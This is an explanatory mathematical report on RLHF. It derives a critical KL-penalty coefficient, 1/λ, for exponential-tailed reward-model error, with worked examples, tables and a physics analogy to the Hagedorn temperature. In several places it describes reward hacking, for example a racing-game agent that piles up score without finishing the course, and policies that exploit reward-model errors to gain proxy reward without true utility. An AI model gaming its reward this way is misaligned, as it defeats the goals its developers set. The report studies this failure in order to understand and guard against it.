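# Exponential-tailed reward error and the critical KL penalty coefficient

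## What are reward error, the KL penalty and an exponential tail?

Developers commonly train a language model to maximize a numerical score, called the reward, minus a KL penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The reward contains errors, which have an exponential tail if the probability of an error larger than x falls roughly like exp(−λx). In that case, the training problem has a best solution only if the coefficient multiplying the penalty is large enough. The threshold is 1/λ, called the critical KL penalty coefficient. Below it, the objective has no maximum, because for every policy there is another that does better.

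### A learned score and its errors

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between alternative answers and use them to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to every possible answer. The base policy, π0, is the model before the reinforcement-learning step, and π is the model after it.

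A reward model learns from a limited number of human judgements, so its score is only a proxy for what the developers want. Call the score U, the proxy reward, and call V the true utility, which is how good the answer really is by the developers' own standard. The error X is the difference, so that

U = V + X.

If an answer's true value V is 2 and its score U is 5, the error X is 3. This setup comes from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which gives the example of a racing game in which an agent ran up a high score without finishing the course. In that case U was large, V was small and nearly all of the score was X. Splitting the score into V and X requires no assumptions, since any two numbers have a difference. The assumptions are about how X behaves. The main one is that X is independent of V, which Kwa and colleagues concede seems to fail in practice.

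Nobody can observe X directly, but one experiment gives a rough view of it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) split its human comparisons into two halves and fitted a separate reward model to each. It trained policies against one model and used the other only to check the results. The two models' scores agreed closely early in training, but later the checking model gave lower scores than the other. The gap probably understates the error, because two reward models built from the same kind of data can share mistakes.

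### The KL penalty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and a base policy π0, it is the average of log(π/π0) over answers y drawn from π:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π0(y)).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the base policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Training then moves both to 0.5. The divergence is

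0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

Making B certain would produce a KL divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. If B had started at a probability of one in a million, the divergence would be 13.8 nats. That is only six times larger for an answer 100,000 times rarer, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of the rarity.

The direction of the comparison also matters. The average is over the trained policy's answers, so, as Lambert explains, the penalty is large when that policy puts substantial probability on answers the base policy hardly ever gave.

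The training objective combines the two quantities:

E[U] − β · KL(π‖π0),

where E[U] is the average proxy reward under π and β is the penalty coefficient. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its start. In the two-answer example, let A score 1 and B score 2. The base policy earns 1.1 on average and the fifty-fifty policy earns 1.5. With β = 0.1 the penalty for the move is about 0.05, and the objective rises from 1.1 to 1.45. With β = 1 the penalty is 0.51 and the objective falls to 0.99, so the move isn't worth making. A smaller one is: the best policy for β = 1 gives B with probability 0.23. For β = 0.1 the best policy gives B more than 99.9 percent of the time.

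The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for the KL penalty, which is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Kwa and colleagues add that a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, and the penalty is supposed to keep the policy producing such answers. They cite 2023 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which true performance began to fall once the KL divergence grew too large.

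The penalty does not correct the reward errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge", since a policy confined to a small region around π0 still maximizes the wrong objective there. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models among the developers who leave the penalty out. Others have set its coefficient very low. In the 2022 experiments on helpful and harmless assistants, the coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 on the reward model's scale. A difference of 0.1 between two answers corresponds to a predicted preference of about 52.5 to 47.5. The researchers suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary.

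### Tails and the moment-generating function

The tail of a random quantity is the probability that it exceeds x, for large x. What matters here is the tail of the reward over answers drawn from the base policy, because the best policy, when one exists, is a reweighted version of π0. It multiplies the base probability of each answer by exp(sU), where s = 1/β, and divides by a total so that the probabilities add up to one. This operation is exponential tilting, s is the tilt strength, and the total is

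Z(s) = E₀[exp(sU)],

the average of exp(sU) under the base policy. Statisticians call Z the moment-generating function of U. In the two-answer example with β = 1, Z(1) = 0.9·e + 0.1·e² = 3.19, and B's new probability is 0.74/3.19 = 0.23, the figure given above.

With two answers, Z(s) is always finite. If rewards have no upper limit, Z(s) can be infinite, and then there is no finite total to divide by. Whether Z(s) is infinite depends on how quickly the tail falls compared with how quickly exp(sx) rises.

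| Tail of the reward | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 20 | Z(s) is finite for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | every s |
| Exponential, exp(−x) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | s below 1 |
| Stretched exponential, exp(−√x) | 0.04 | 0.01 | no positive s |
| Power law, x⁻³ | 0.001 | 0.0001 | no positive s |

A Gaussian tail falls faster than any exp(sx) can rise, so the average of exp(sx), Z(s) = exp(s²/2), is finite for every s. A power-law tail falls so slowly that Z(s) diverges for every positive s. An exponential tail lies between them. With density λ·exp(−λx), Z(s) is the integral of λ·exp(−(λ − s)x) over positive x, which equals λ/(λ − s) when s is below λ and diverges otherwise.

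The tails also differ in how much the probability of exceeding a given reward falls when that reward is raised by one unit. For an exponential tail, each unit multiplies the probability by the same factor, exp(−λ). For a Gaussian, the proportional drop grows steadily. Of the draws that lie more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than one in a hundred lie more than 5 above it. For the power law in the table, the proportional drop shrinks, from a quarter between 10 and 11 to 3 percent between 100 and 101.

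Real tails are rarely pure exponentials, so the tail rate λ is defined as the limit of −log P(X > x)/x as x grows, which ignores factors that vary more slowly than an exponential. For example, a gamma distribution's tail is an exponential times a power of x, and it has the same rate as the exponential alone. Such factors can still determine whether Z(s) is finite at exactly s = λ, where it is infinite for a pure exponential. The rate is infinite for a Gaussian, which makes the threshold 1/λ zero, and zero for a power law, which makes the threshold infinite.

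The definition applies to both U and X. If both tails of the true utility V fall faster than every exponential, U has the same rate as X, whether or not X and V are independent.

### How the exponential became the boundary

In 2023 Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa studied a simpler kind of optimization, without a KL penalty. They took V and X to be independent, kept only the outcomes whose score U exceeded a cutoff t, and worked out how the average of V changed as t rose. They remarked that if both tails look like exp(−x^c), the behavior switches at c = 1.

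The reason is that V and X are most likely to add up to t through the split that makes v^c + x^c smallest. Suppose t = 10. With c = 2, an even split gives 25 + 25 = 50 and a lopsided split of 10 and 0 gives 100, so high scores usually come with a fair amount of real value. With c = 1/2, the even split gives about 4.5 and the lopsided one about 3.2, so a high score usually comes from one extreme quantity and one ordinary one. If the error has the heavier tail, the extreme one is the error. With c = 1, every split gives 10, so none is favored.

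Their theorems, which reappear in the 2024 paper, do not cover exponential-tailed error. The pessimistic theorem, in which selection yields no extra V, requires an error tail heavier than exponential. The optimistic theorem, in which V grows without limit, requires a tail where each further unit of error becomes ever harder to reach, but for an exponential tail the difficulty stays constant.

Kwa and colleagues then replaced the cutoff with the KL divergence, which is closer to what developers do. They proved that when the reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence, and no coefficient β can prevent this. They called it "catastrophic Goodhart" when such policies gain reward but no true utility, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For light tails, they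 showed that bounding the divergence also bounds the average reward.

Under that division into heavy and light, exponential and Gaussian tails both count as light. This grouping is right for a fixed limit on the divergence, but the two tails behave differently under a fixed coefficient β. A Gaussian reward has an optimal policy at every positive β, while an exponential one has an optimal policy only when β is above 1/λ. The coefficient of 0.001 from the 2022 experiments would be below this threshold for any exponential tail with a rate λ under 1,000.

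### Terms and symbols that clash

Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if exp(tx)·P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive t. An exponential tail with rate λ is not heavy-tailed by this definition, because the product goes to zero for any t below λ. Probability theorists make the same distinction. For example, *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) classifies the exponential, the gamma and all bounded distributions as light-tailed. This report uses "heavy-tailed" in the same sense, but "light-tailed" is too coarse a term here because it covers both the Gaussian and the exponential.

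"Subexponential" has two conflicting meanings. In heavy-tail theory, it describes tails that decay more slowly than an exponential. The formal condition, as in *Tube formula for spherically contoured random fields with subexponential marginals* (2025), is that the sum of two independent draws is about twice as likely to exceed a large x as a single draw is, which means that a large sum nearly always comes from one large draw. In concentration theory, which bounds how far random quantities stray from their averages, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) uses "sub-exponential" for tails that decay at least as fast as some exponential. The exponential distribution itself meets the concentration definition but not the heavy-tail one, because for two exponential draws with rate λ the ratio of probabilities is 1 + λx, which grows without limit instead of approaching 2. The hyphen doesn't reliably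 distinguish the two meanings, since *Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions* (2024) omits it but uses the concentration sense.

The symbols conflict as well. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, writes the penalty as (1/β)·KL, so a larger β means a weaker penalty, and β = 10 there corresponds to β = 0.1 here. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) writes the coefficient as η⁻¹. λ is the penalty coefficient in the 2022 assistant experiments and a tilt strength in one of the proofs by Kwa and colleagues. In *High-Dimensional Statistics* it is a scale rather than a rate, so a larger λ allows a heavier tail. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tilt by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward, so their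 λ is β in the notation used here. They write θ for the exponent called c above, which is 2 for Gaussian-like tails, 1 for exponential tails and below 1 for heavy tails. In Lambert's book, θ stands for the parameters of a neural network.

From here on the symbols have the following meanings only.

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| π0, π | base policy, trained policy | none |
| U, V, X | proxy reward, true utility, error, with U = V + X | reward |
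| β | penalty coefficient in E[U] − β·KL | reward per nat |
| s = 1/β | tilt strength | nats per unit of reward |
| Z(s) | moment-generating function of U under π0 | none |
| λ | tail rate | nats per unit of reward |
| β_c = 1/λ | critical coefficient | reward per nat |

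## Why does an optimal policy exist only when the coefficient exceeds 1/λ?

The training objective is E[U] − β·KL(π‖π0). Whether an optimal policy exists depends on Z(1/β), the average of exp(U/β) under the base policy π0. If Z(1/β) is finite, no policy can score more than β·log Z(1/β), and the tilted policy normally reaches that value. If Z(1/β) is infinite, policies can score arbitrarily high, so none is optimal. When the reward's tail decays exponentially at rate λ, Z(1/β) is finite for β above 1/λ and infinite for β below it.

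### The best value and the policy that reaches it

Suppose Z(1/β) is finite, and write π* for the tilted policy:

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z(1/β).

Now take any policy π whose average reward and KL divergence are both finite. The trick is to measure how far π lies from π* instead of from π0. Substituting the definition of π* gives, for each answer y,

log(π(y)/π*(y)) = log(π(y)/π0(y)) − U(y)/β + log Z(1/β).

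Average every term over answers drawn from π. The left side becomes KL(π‖π*), and the first term on the right becomes KL(π‖π0):

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π0) − E[U]/β + log Z(1/β).

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π0) = β·log Z(1/β) − β·KL(π‖π*).

The left side is the training objective. On the right, only the last term depends on π, so the best policy minimizes KL(π‖π*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. This follows from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, which is an equality only at x = 1. If x = π*(y)/π(y), the average of x − 1 over answers drawn from π is the sum of π*(y) − π(y) over the answers π can give, which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. The average of log x, which is −KL(π‖π*), is therefore also at most zero. So no policy scores more than β·log Z(1/β), and only π* reaches that score.

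The two-answer example with β = 1 confirms this. Z(1) was 3.19, so the best value is log 3.19 = 1.16. The base policy scored 1.10 and the fifty-fifty policy scored 0.99. Their shortfalls of 0.06 and 0.17 equal their KL divergences from π*.

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) traces this result to a 1902 work by Gibbs, hence the name "Gibbs variational principle", and describes it as the dual of a formula that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1975. Many writers name both after Donsker and Varadhan. The proof above is close to the calculus-free proof in Dymetman's *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). Dymetman remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered the tilted form independently, after control theorists had used it in the 2000s.

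The tilted policy must also have a finite average reward, since otherwise its score is infinity minus infinity. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) states this condition separately from the finiteness of Z. Without it, β·log Z(1/β) is still the least upper bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that the tilted policy attains it. For a tail with rate λ, the extra condition can matter only when β is exactly 1/λ. When β is larger, Z stays finite under a slightly stronger tilt, and the exponential factor from that extra tilt eventually outgrows U, so the average of U is finite.

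### The pure exponential

In the simplest case, every answer has the same true utility, say zero, so the reward equals the error. If the error has density λ·exp(−λx) for positive x under the base policy, then Z(s) = λ/(λ − s) for s below λ, as before.

Tilting multiplies the density by exp(x/β), which turns exp(−λx) into exp(−(λ − 1/β)x). The result is another exponential distribution with the lower rate λ − 1/β. Its mean is 1/(λ − 1/β), compared with 1/λ before training, and the best value is

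β·log Z(1/β) = β·log(βλ/(βλ − 1)).

With λ = 1 and β = 2, the rate falls from 1 to 1/2 and the average reward doubles from 1 to 2. Setting π = π* in the KL equation above gives the divergence from the base policy, E[U]/β − log Z(1/β) = 1 − log 2 = 0.307 nats. The objective is then 2 − 2 × 0.307 = 1.386, matching the formula's 2·log 2, compared with 1 for the base policy. Lowering the rate further reduces the objective. A policy with rate 1/4 has an average reward of 4, but its divergence is 1.614 nats, so its objective is 0.77, lower than the base policy's.

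As β falls toward 1/λ, the rate of the tilted policy falls toward zero and its average reward grows without limit. At β = 1/λ, the formula gives a density that is constant over all positive rewards, and for smaller β the density keeps increasing with reward. In both cases the area under the density is infinite, so it can't be a probability distribution.

The failure of the formula for π* does not yet prove that the problem has no solution, because a policy of a different form might still be optimal.

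### Keeping only the high rewards

We can show this without calculus by using a cruder kind of policy, which gives only answers with reward above a cutoff t, in the same proportions as the base policy. Its score is its expected reward minus the KL penalty.

The base policy gives an answer above t with probability exp(−λt), so the new policy makes each answer it keeps exp(λt) times more likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the kept answers, which is λt because the factor is the same for all of them.

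An exponential distribution is memoryless, so among draws that exceed t, the excess over t has the same distribution as the original reward, with mean 1/λ. The average reward among those draws is therefore t + 1/λ.

The objective is therefore

t + 1/λ − βλt = 1/λ + t·(1 − βλ).

If βλ is below 1, the factor multiplying the cutoff t is positive, so the score rises without bound as t increases. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, a cutoff of 10 gives a score of 6 and a cutoff of 100 gives 51.

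None of these policies is optimal, because a higher cutoff always does better. Nor can a cleverer policy reach an infinite score. Apply the upper bound from the variational formula with the coefficient 2/λ, for which Z is 2. It shows that every policy satisfies

E[U] ≤ (2/λ)·(KL(π‖π0) + log 2).

A policy with finite divergence thus has a finite average reward and a finite score. Some cutoff policy scores higher, so no optimal policy exists.

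The score can grow without limit even if the policy rarely gives extreme answers. Suppose it behaves like the base policy 99 percent of the time and like the cutoff policy 1 percent of the time. Its average reward rises by 0.01t. Its KL divergence is at most 0.01λt, because mixing the cutoff policy with the base policy reduces the divergence at least in proportion to the cutoff policy's share. The score is therefore at least 1/λ + 0.01t·(1 − βλ), which grows without limit as t increases when βλ is below 1.

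The cutoff calculation relies on the exact exponential shape, but a small change extends the conclusion to any tail with rate λ. We can discard the answers with reward above some level n and tilt the rest. The total for this policy is Z_n, the part of Z(1/β) that comes from rewards up to n, and by the same algebra as before, the policy scores exactly β·log Z_n. As n rises, Z_n approaches Z(1/β), so the scores have no upper limit if Z(1/β) is infinite. This happens whenever 1/β exceeds λ, because Z(s) is at least exp(st)·P(U > t) for every t, and at s = 1/β the first factor grows faster with t than the second shrinks.

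The argument so far concerns a single prompt. Training averages the objective over many prompts, whose rewards may have different tail rates. With a finite set of prompts, if the objective for any one of them is unbounded above, so is the average. The prompt with the smallest λ therefore determines the threshold for the whole set.

### The price of a unit of reward

The cutoff policy raises the average reward by t and the KL divergence by λt nats, so each unit of reward adds λ nats. The coefficient β converts nats into reward. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) applies the same idea to decision-makers with limited resources and describes the inverse of this coefficient as an exchange rate between information and utility. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) likewise penalizes each nat of KL divergence instead of setting a hard ceiling on it. Each unit of reward therefore adds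 a penalty of βλ. When βλ is below 1, this penalty is smaller than the reward gained, so increasing t always raises the objective, however large t already is.

Cutoff policies are not the cheapest way to raise the reward, though. Dymetman's identity also shows that, among all policies with a given average reward, the tilted one has the smallest divergence from the base policy. For the pure exponential, the smallest divergence that gives an average reward of m is

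λm − 1 − log(λm).

Differentiating with respect to m gives the rate at which the KL divergence grows, λ − 1/m nats per unit of m. This rate is zero at the base policy, where m = 1/λ, and rises toward λ without reaching it. Training should stop where the penalty grows by 1 per unit of m, so β·(λ − 1/m) = 1. Solving for m gives 1/(λ − 1/β), the mean of the tilted policy found earlier. If β is at or below 1/λ, the penalty always grows by less than 1 per unit of m, so there is no stopping point.

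The case β = 1/λ is the delicate one. Every cutoff policy then scores exactly 1/λ, the same as the base policy, so cutoffs alone would suggest that nothing goes wrong. The tilted policies do better. At an average reward of m, the next unit costs 1 − 1/(λm), which leaves a net gain of 1/(λm). The gains shrink as m grows, but their sum still diverges, and the score is

(1 + log(λm))/λ.

No policy with the same average reward can score higher, so this logarithmic growth is the fastest possible. Raising the score by 1/λ requires multiplying the average reward by e (about 2.718).

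The table follows exponential policies with rising average reward under three coefficients, with λ = 1 throughout.

| Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Score, β = 2 | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.39 | 1.69 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 0.77 | 2.39 | 3.19 |
| 10 | 6.70 | −3.39 | 3.30 | 6.65 |
| 100 | 94.4 | −88.8 | 5.61 | 52.8 |
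| 1,000 | 992 | −984 | 7.91 | 504 |

For β = 2, the score peaks at an average reward of 2 and then falls. For β = 0.5, it eventually rises by about half a unit for each additional unit of average reward. For β = 1, it keeps rising, but so slowly that it reaches only 14.8 at an average reward of one million.

For a Gaussian reward with mean zero and standard deviation σ, raising the average reward further from m takes m/σ² nats of divergence per unit. This rate grows without limit as m increases, so for every positive β there is a point beyond which the penalty outweighs any further gain in reward. For a power law, the divergence needed per unit can be made arbitrarily small. Kwa and colleagues show this by moving a probability of c/t onto rewards above t, which raises the average reward by about c or more while the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. With an exponential tail, the same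 construction raises the average reward by about c, but the divergence approaches λc, which is again λ nats per unit.

### The condition in published results

Dymetman requires Z(1/β) to be finite and notes that this condition is always met if the number of possible answers is finite or the reward has an upper limit. Many papers on language models make assumptions like these, so the threshold never comes up. For example, Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, uses the identity to train a model on answers from an older copy of itself, and measures the KL divergence from that copy. The result holds for every positive β because Zhang assumes a finite vocabulary, answers of limited length and a bounded reward.

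Mroueh considers unbounded rewards more realistic, since reward models usually end in a layer whose output has no built-in limit, but presents the tilted policy as the solution for every positive coefficient. The missing restriction appears later in the paper, in the treatment of "sub-gamma" rewards, which have a scale parameter c and an upper bound on log Z(s) that holds when s is below 1/c. In the notation used here, the bound guarantees an optimal policy only for β above c. A pure exponential reward with rate λ is sub-gamma with c = 1/λ, so for that reward the guarantee begins exactly at the critical coefficient.

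The omission matters more in a theorem by Kwa and colleagues about the optimal policy as β falls to zero when the error and the true utility are both light-tailed. They count exponential error as light-tailed, but with an independent exponential error, no optimal policy exists once β falls to 1/λ. The theorem therefore needs a stronger assumption, such as that Z(s) is finite for every s.

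## How does the proxy reward grow as the penalty weakens?

As β falls toward β_c = 1/λ, the optimal policy's average proxy reward rises slowly at first and then very quickly. For a pure exponential tail, the gain over the base policy is inversely proportional to β − β_c. For some other tails with the same rate λ, the average reward is still modest at β_c, even though no optimal policy exists for any smaller β.

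### Growth under a pure exponential tail

For the pure exponential reward of the previous section, the optimal policy's average is β/(βλ − 1). Substituting λ = 1/β_c turns this into

E[U] = β_c + β_c²/(β − β_c).

The first term is the base policy's average proxy reward, and the second is the gain from training. Halving the coefficient's distance from the threshold doubles this gain. For any λ, the average proxy reward is 11 times the base average when the coefficient is 10 percent above the threshold, and 101 times when it is 1 percent above.

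The table shows the optimal policy for λ = 1. The last column gives the average for a Gaussian reward that starts with the same mean and variance, both equal to 1.

| β | Average reward | Variance | KL divergence (nats) | Best score | Average, Gaussian reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 0.006 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.31 | 1.39 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 9 | 0.90 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
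| 1.1 | 11 | 121 | 7.6 | 2.64 | 1.91 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 10,201 | 95.4 | 4.66 | 1.99 |

At β = 10, the exponential and Gaussian rewards have almost the same average. Lowering β from 10 to 2 adds less than one unit to the exponential average, while lowering it from 1.1 to 1.01 adds 90. The Gaussian average, 1 + 1/β, changes smoothly as β passes 1.

The tilted distribution is still exponential, so every quantile grows in proportion to the mean, and the high average does not depend on a few extreme answers. At β = 1.01, half of the policy's answers have a reward above 70. The base policy produces such answers with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻³¹.

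The maximum value of the objective rises much more slowly than the average reward. At β = 1.01, the penalty cancels 96.3 of the 101 units of reward. As β falls from 1.1 to 1.01, the average reward grows ninefold, but the objective's maximum less than doubles. Anyone who tracked only the objective would therefore see little sign of the threshold.

### Why the variance grows faster

The average and the variance both come from log Z(s). Differentiating it once gives

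E₀[U·exp(sU)]/Z(s),

which is the average of U under the tilted policy. Differentiating again gives the variance of U under that policy. For the pure exponential, log Z(s) = −log(1 − s/λ), so the average is 1/(λ − s) and the variance is 1/(λ − s)². Near the threshold, λ − s is roughly proportional to β − β_c, so the variance grows as the inverse square of the distance.

This variance also measures how sensitive the policy is to the coefficient β. Since s = 1/β, lowering β by a small amount d raises s by about d/β², which raises the average reward by about d/β² times the variance. With λ = 1, lowering β by 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the average reward at β = 2 and about 1.1 at β = 1.1. Lowering β from 1.02 to 1.01 raises the average from 51 to 101. A developer who lowered β in equal steps could therefore see many small changes followed by a very large one.

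### In what sense this is a phase transition

In statistical physics, Z is the partition function, and its logarithm determines a system's free energy. A phase transition is a point where the free energy stops being a smooth function of temperature or another control variable. Here the control variable is s. For s below λ, log Z(s) has derivatives of every order, because differentiating only brings in powers of U, and exponential decay at rate λ − s outweighs any power. For s above λ, Z(s) is infinite.

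The average reward corresponds to the order parameter, the quantity physicists use to tell phases apart. It is finite when β is above β_c, but below β_c no optimal policy exists. The analogy is weakest here, because water has a stable phase on both sides of its boiling point, while this problem has a solution only above β_c. A sharp phase transition requires an infinitely large system. In this problem, the infinite range of possible rewards takes the place of infinite size, and capping the reward would smooth the transition.

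When β is below β_c, the objective has no maximum, so it doesn't determine where training ends up. Kwa and colleagues discuss the same situation for heavy-tailed rewards, where no β is large enough to give a maximum. They expect the outcome to depend on the training dynamics, and think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence both go to infinity than that the divergence shrinks to zero. With an exponential tail, a bounded divergence also bounds the average reward, so the reward can grow without limit only in the first of these outcomes.

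### The factor in front of the exponential

The tail rate λ fixes the position of the threshold but not what happens there. Suppose the base policy's reward has a density proportional to

x^(−a)·exp(−λx) for x above 1.

Every such density has tail rate λ, whatever the power a. Tilting with s = λ cancels the exponential and leaves the power law x^(−a). The behavior at the threshold depends on the value of a, because the area under x^(−a) is finite only if a is above 1, and its average is finite only if a is above 2.

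The table gives the optimal policy's average reward for three values of a, again with λ = 1.

| β | a = 0 | a = 3/2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 2 | 1.57 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.90 | 1.47 |
| 1.1 | 12 | 3.55 | 1.75 |
| 1.01 | 102 | 9.49 | 1.94 |
| 1.001 | 1,002 | 28.6 | 1.99 |
| 1 | No optimum, scores unbounded | No optimum, scores stay below 2.42 | 2 |
| Below 1 | No optimum, scores unbounded | No optimum, scores unbounded | No optimum, scores unbounded |

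**When a is at most 1**, Z(s) and the best score both diverge as s approaches λ. The pure exponential has a = 0. For any a below 1, the average reward near the threshold is about (1 − a)/(λ − s), so the inverse-distance law still holds with a different constant. At a = 1, the average reward grows more slowly by a logarithmic factor.

**When a is above 1 and at most 2**, Z(λ) is finite, but the tilted policy at the threshold has an infinite average reward. For a = 3/2, the average grows roughly as one over the square root of the distance to the threshold, so near the threshold, a distance 100 times smaller gives an average about 10 times larger. For a = 2, the average grows more slowly, as the logarithm of one over the distance. At the threshold, the scores have a finite least upper bound, β_c·log Z(λ), which is 2.42 for a = 3/2. No policy attains this bound, because only the tilted policy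 could, and its score would be infinity minus infinity.

**When a is above 2**, the average reward stays finite down to β_c, where an optimal policy still exists. For a = 3, that policy has an average reward of 2, a KL divergence of 0.48 nats and a score of 1.52, none of which would look alarming.

Yet for any smaller β the scores are unbounded, as they are for every tail with rate λ. The extra factor only delays their growth, by adding about a·log t nats to the KL divergence of a policy that keeps only answers with a reward above t. The delay can be very long. At β = 0.99 and a = 3, such a policy overtakes the policy that was optimal at β = 1 only when t exceeds about 2,100. The base policy produces a reward that high with probability below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰, so although the threshold is mathematically exact, sampling would not come close to finding the answers responsible for it.

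At the threshold, the average reward can also change enormously with almost no change in the score. The optimal policy's reward there follows a power law, which is heavy-tailed, although the base policy's reward was not. The result of Kwa and colleagues for heavy tails therefore applies, so other policies with far higher average rewards lie at a tiny KL divergence from the optimal one. A policy's score falls short of the best score by β times this divergence. When a = 3 and β = β_c, the optimal policy has an average reward of 2 and scores about 1.52, and some policies with an average reward of a million score almost exactly the same. They behave like the optimal policy nearly all the time and very rarely give an answer with an enormous reward. This resembles water at its boiling point, where liquid and vapor can coexist because neither has the lower free energy.

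### Steep and non-steep families

Statisticians have names for these differences. The tilted policies for all s with finite Z(s) form an exponential family. *Non-Steepness and Maximum Likelihood Estimation Properties of the Truncated Multivariate Normal Distributions* (Levine, Richards and Su, 2023) gives the standard definitions, citing Ole Barndorff-Nielsen. A family is regular if the set of allowed parameters is open, meaning it contains none of its boundary points. It is steep if the gradient of log Z grows without limit as the parameter approaches any boundary point. With a single parameter s, that gradient is the average reward.

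| Power a | Allowed tilts | Type of family | Average reward as β falls to β_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | s below λ | Regular and steep | Goes to infinity |
| Above 1, at most 2 | s up to and including λ | Steep but not regular | Goes to infinity |
| Above 2 | s up to and including λ | Not steep | Stays finite |

Levine and colleagues note that most exponential families in practical use are regular. They give the inverse Gaussian, whose density has a tail with a = 3/2, as an example of a steep family that is not regular. Non-steep families are scarcer. One is the family of normal distributions cut off on one side, for which del Castillo proved the result in one dimension and Levine and colleagues in several. This scarcity is weak evidence about reward models, because statisticians choose families partly for convenience and a neural network's scores need not follow any of them.

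Steepness also determines which average rewards tilting can produce. Sei and Matsuzoe (2025), in *Open problems in information geometry*, cite a theorem that a family is steep exactly when its averages fill the interior of the convex hull of the possible values, which in one dimension means every average strictly between the lowest and highest possible values. With a = 3, the possible rewards run from 1 to infinity, but the tilted averages run only from 1 to 2, even if we allow negative s.

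For any average reward m above 2, a policy's KL divergence can come arbitrarily close to λm − log Z(λ) but never reach it, so no policy attains the lowest divergence for that average. Each further unit of average reward adds exactly λ nats to this lower limit, whereas under the pure exponential the increase per unit only approached λ. Kwa and colleagues' proof that a bounded KL divergence implies a bounded average reward assumes that the policy with the lowest divergence for a given average is a tilted one. That assumption fails here for averages above 2, but the conclusion still holds because λm − log Z(λ) increases with m.

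### The same threshold in physics and control theory

Physicists found this singularity in the 1960s while studying hadrons, the particles made of quarks. Rolf Hagedorn concluded that the number of hadron types grows with mass m roughly as m^(−b)·exp(m/T_H), where T_H is now called the Hagedorn temperature. In a gas of hadrons at temperature T, each type has a weight that falls as exp(−m/T). As *The Hagedorn Temperature and Partition Thermodynamics* explains, the sum over types diverges for every T above T_H. The reward problem has the same competition between a growing and a decaying exponential, with the tilt in place of the number of types and the base probability in place of the thermal weight.

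The power b plays the same role as a, but the thermal sum contains a further factor of m^(3/2), so b corresponds to a + 3/2. *Melting Hadrons, Boiling Quarks* (Rafelski, 2015) traces how estimates of b changed. Hagedorn's original value of 5/2 corresponds to a = 1, so the pressure and the energy density both diverge at T_H. By the mid-1970s, calculations suggested a value near 3, for which the pressure is finite but the energy density still diverges. Rafelski favors a value between 3.5 and 4. The energy density is finite when b is above 7/2, which *The thermodynamics of large-N QCD and the nature of metastable phases* (2020) assumes. At exactly 7/2 it diverges logarithmically, although Rafelski's table lists it as finite.

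The interpretation changed along with the exponent. *The quark-gluon plasma* (Braun-Munzinger, Redlich and Stachel, 2025) recounts that the divergences led Hagedorn to regard T_H as the highest possible temperature of hadronic matter. Physicists usually link a finite energy density at T_H to a transition into a new phase, which they now identify as a plasma of free quarks and gluons. The infinite sum showed where the hadron model failed, and physicists needed a different theory to describe matter beyond that point. Similarly, the model of unlimited exponential rewards can't predict what a real training run would do below β_c.

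Measuring λ from a sample of rewards is difficult because, over a limited range, a steeper power and a slower exponential can look alike. The hadron data have the same problem. Rafelski reports fits to the observed particle masses with b fixed at values from 2.5 to 6. All fitted about equally well, but the estimate of T_H fell from 165 to 123 MeV as b rose.

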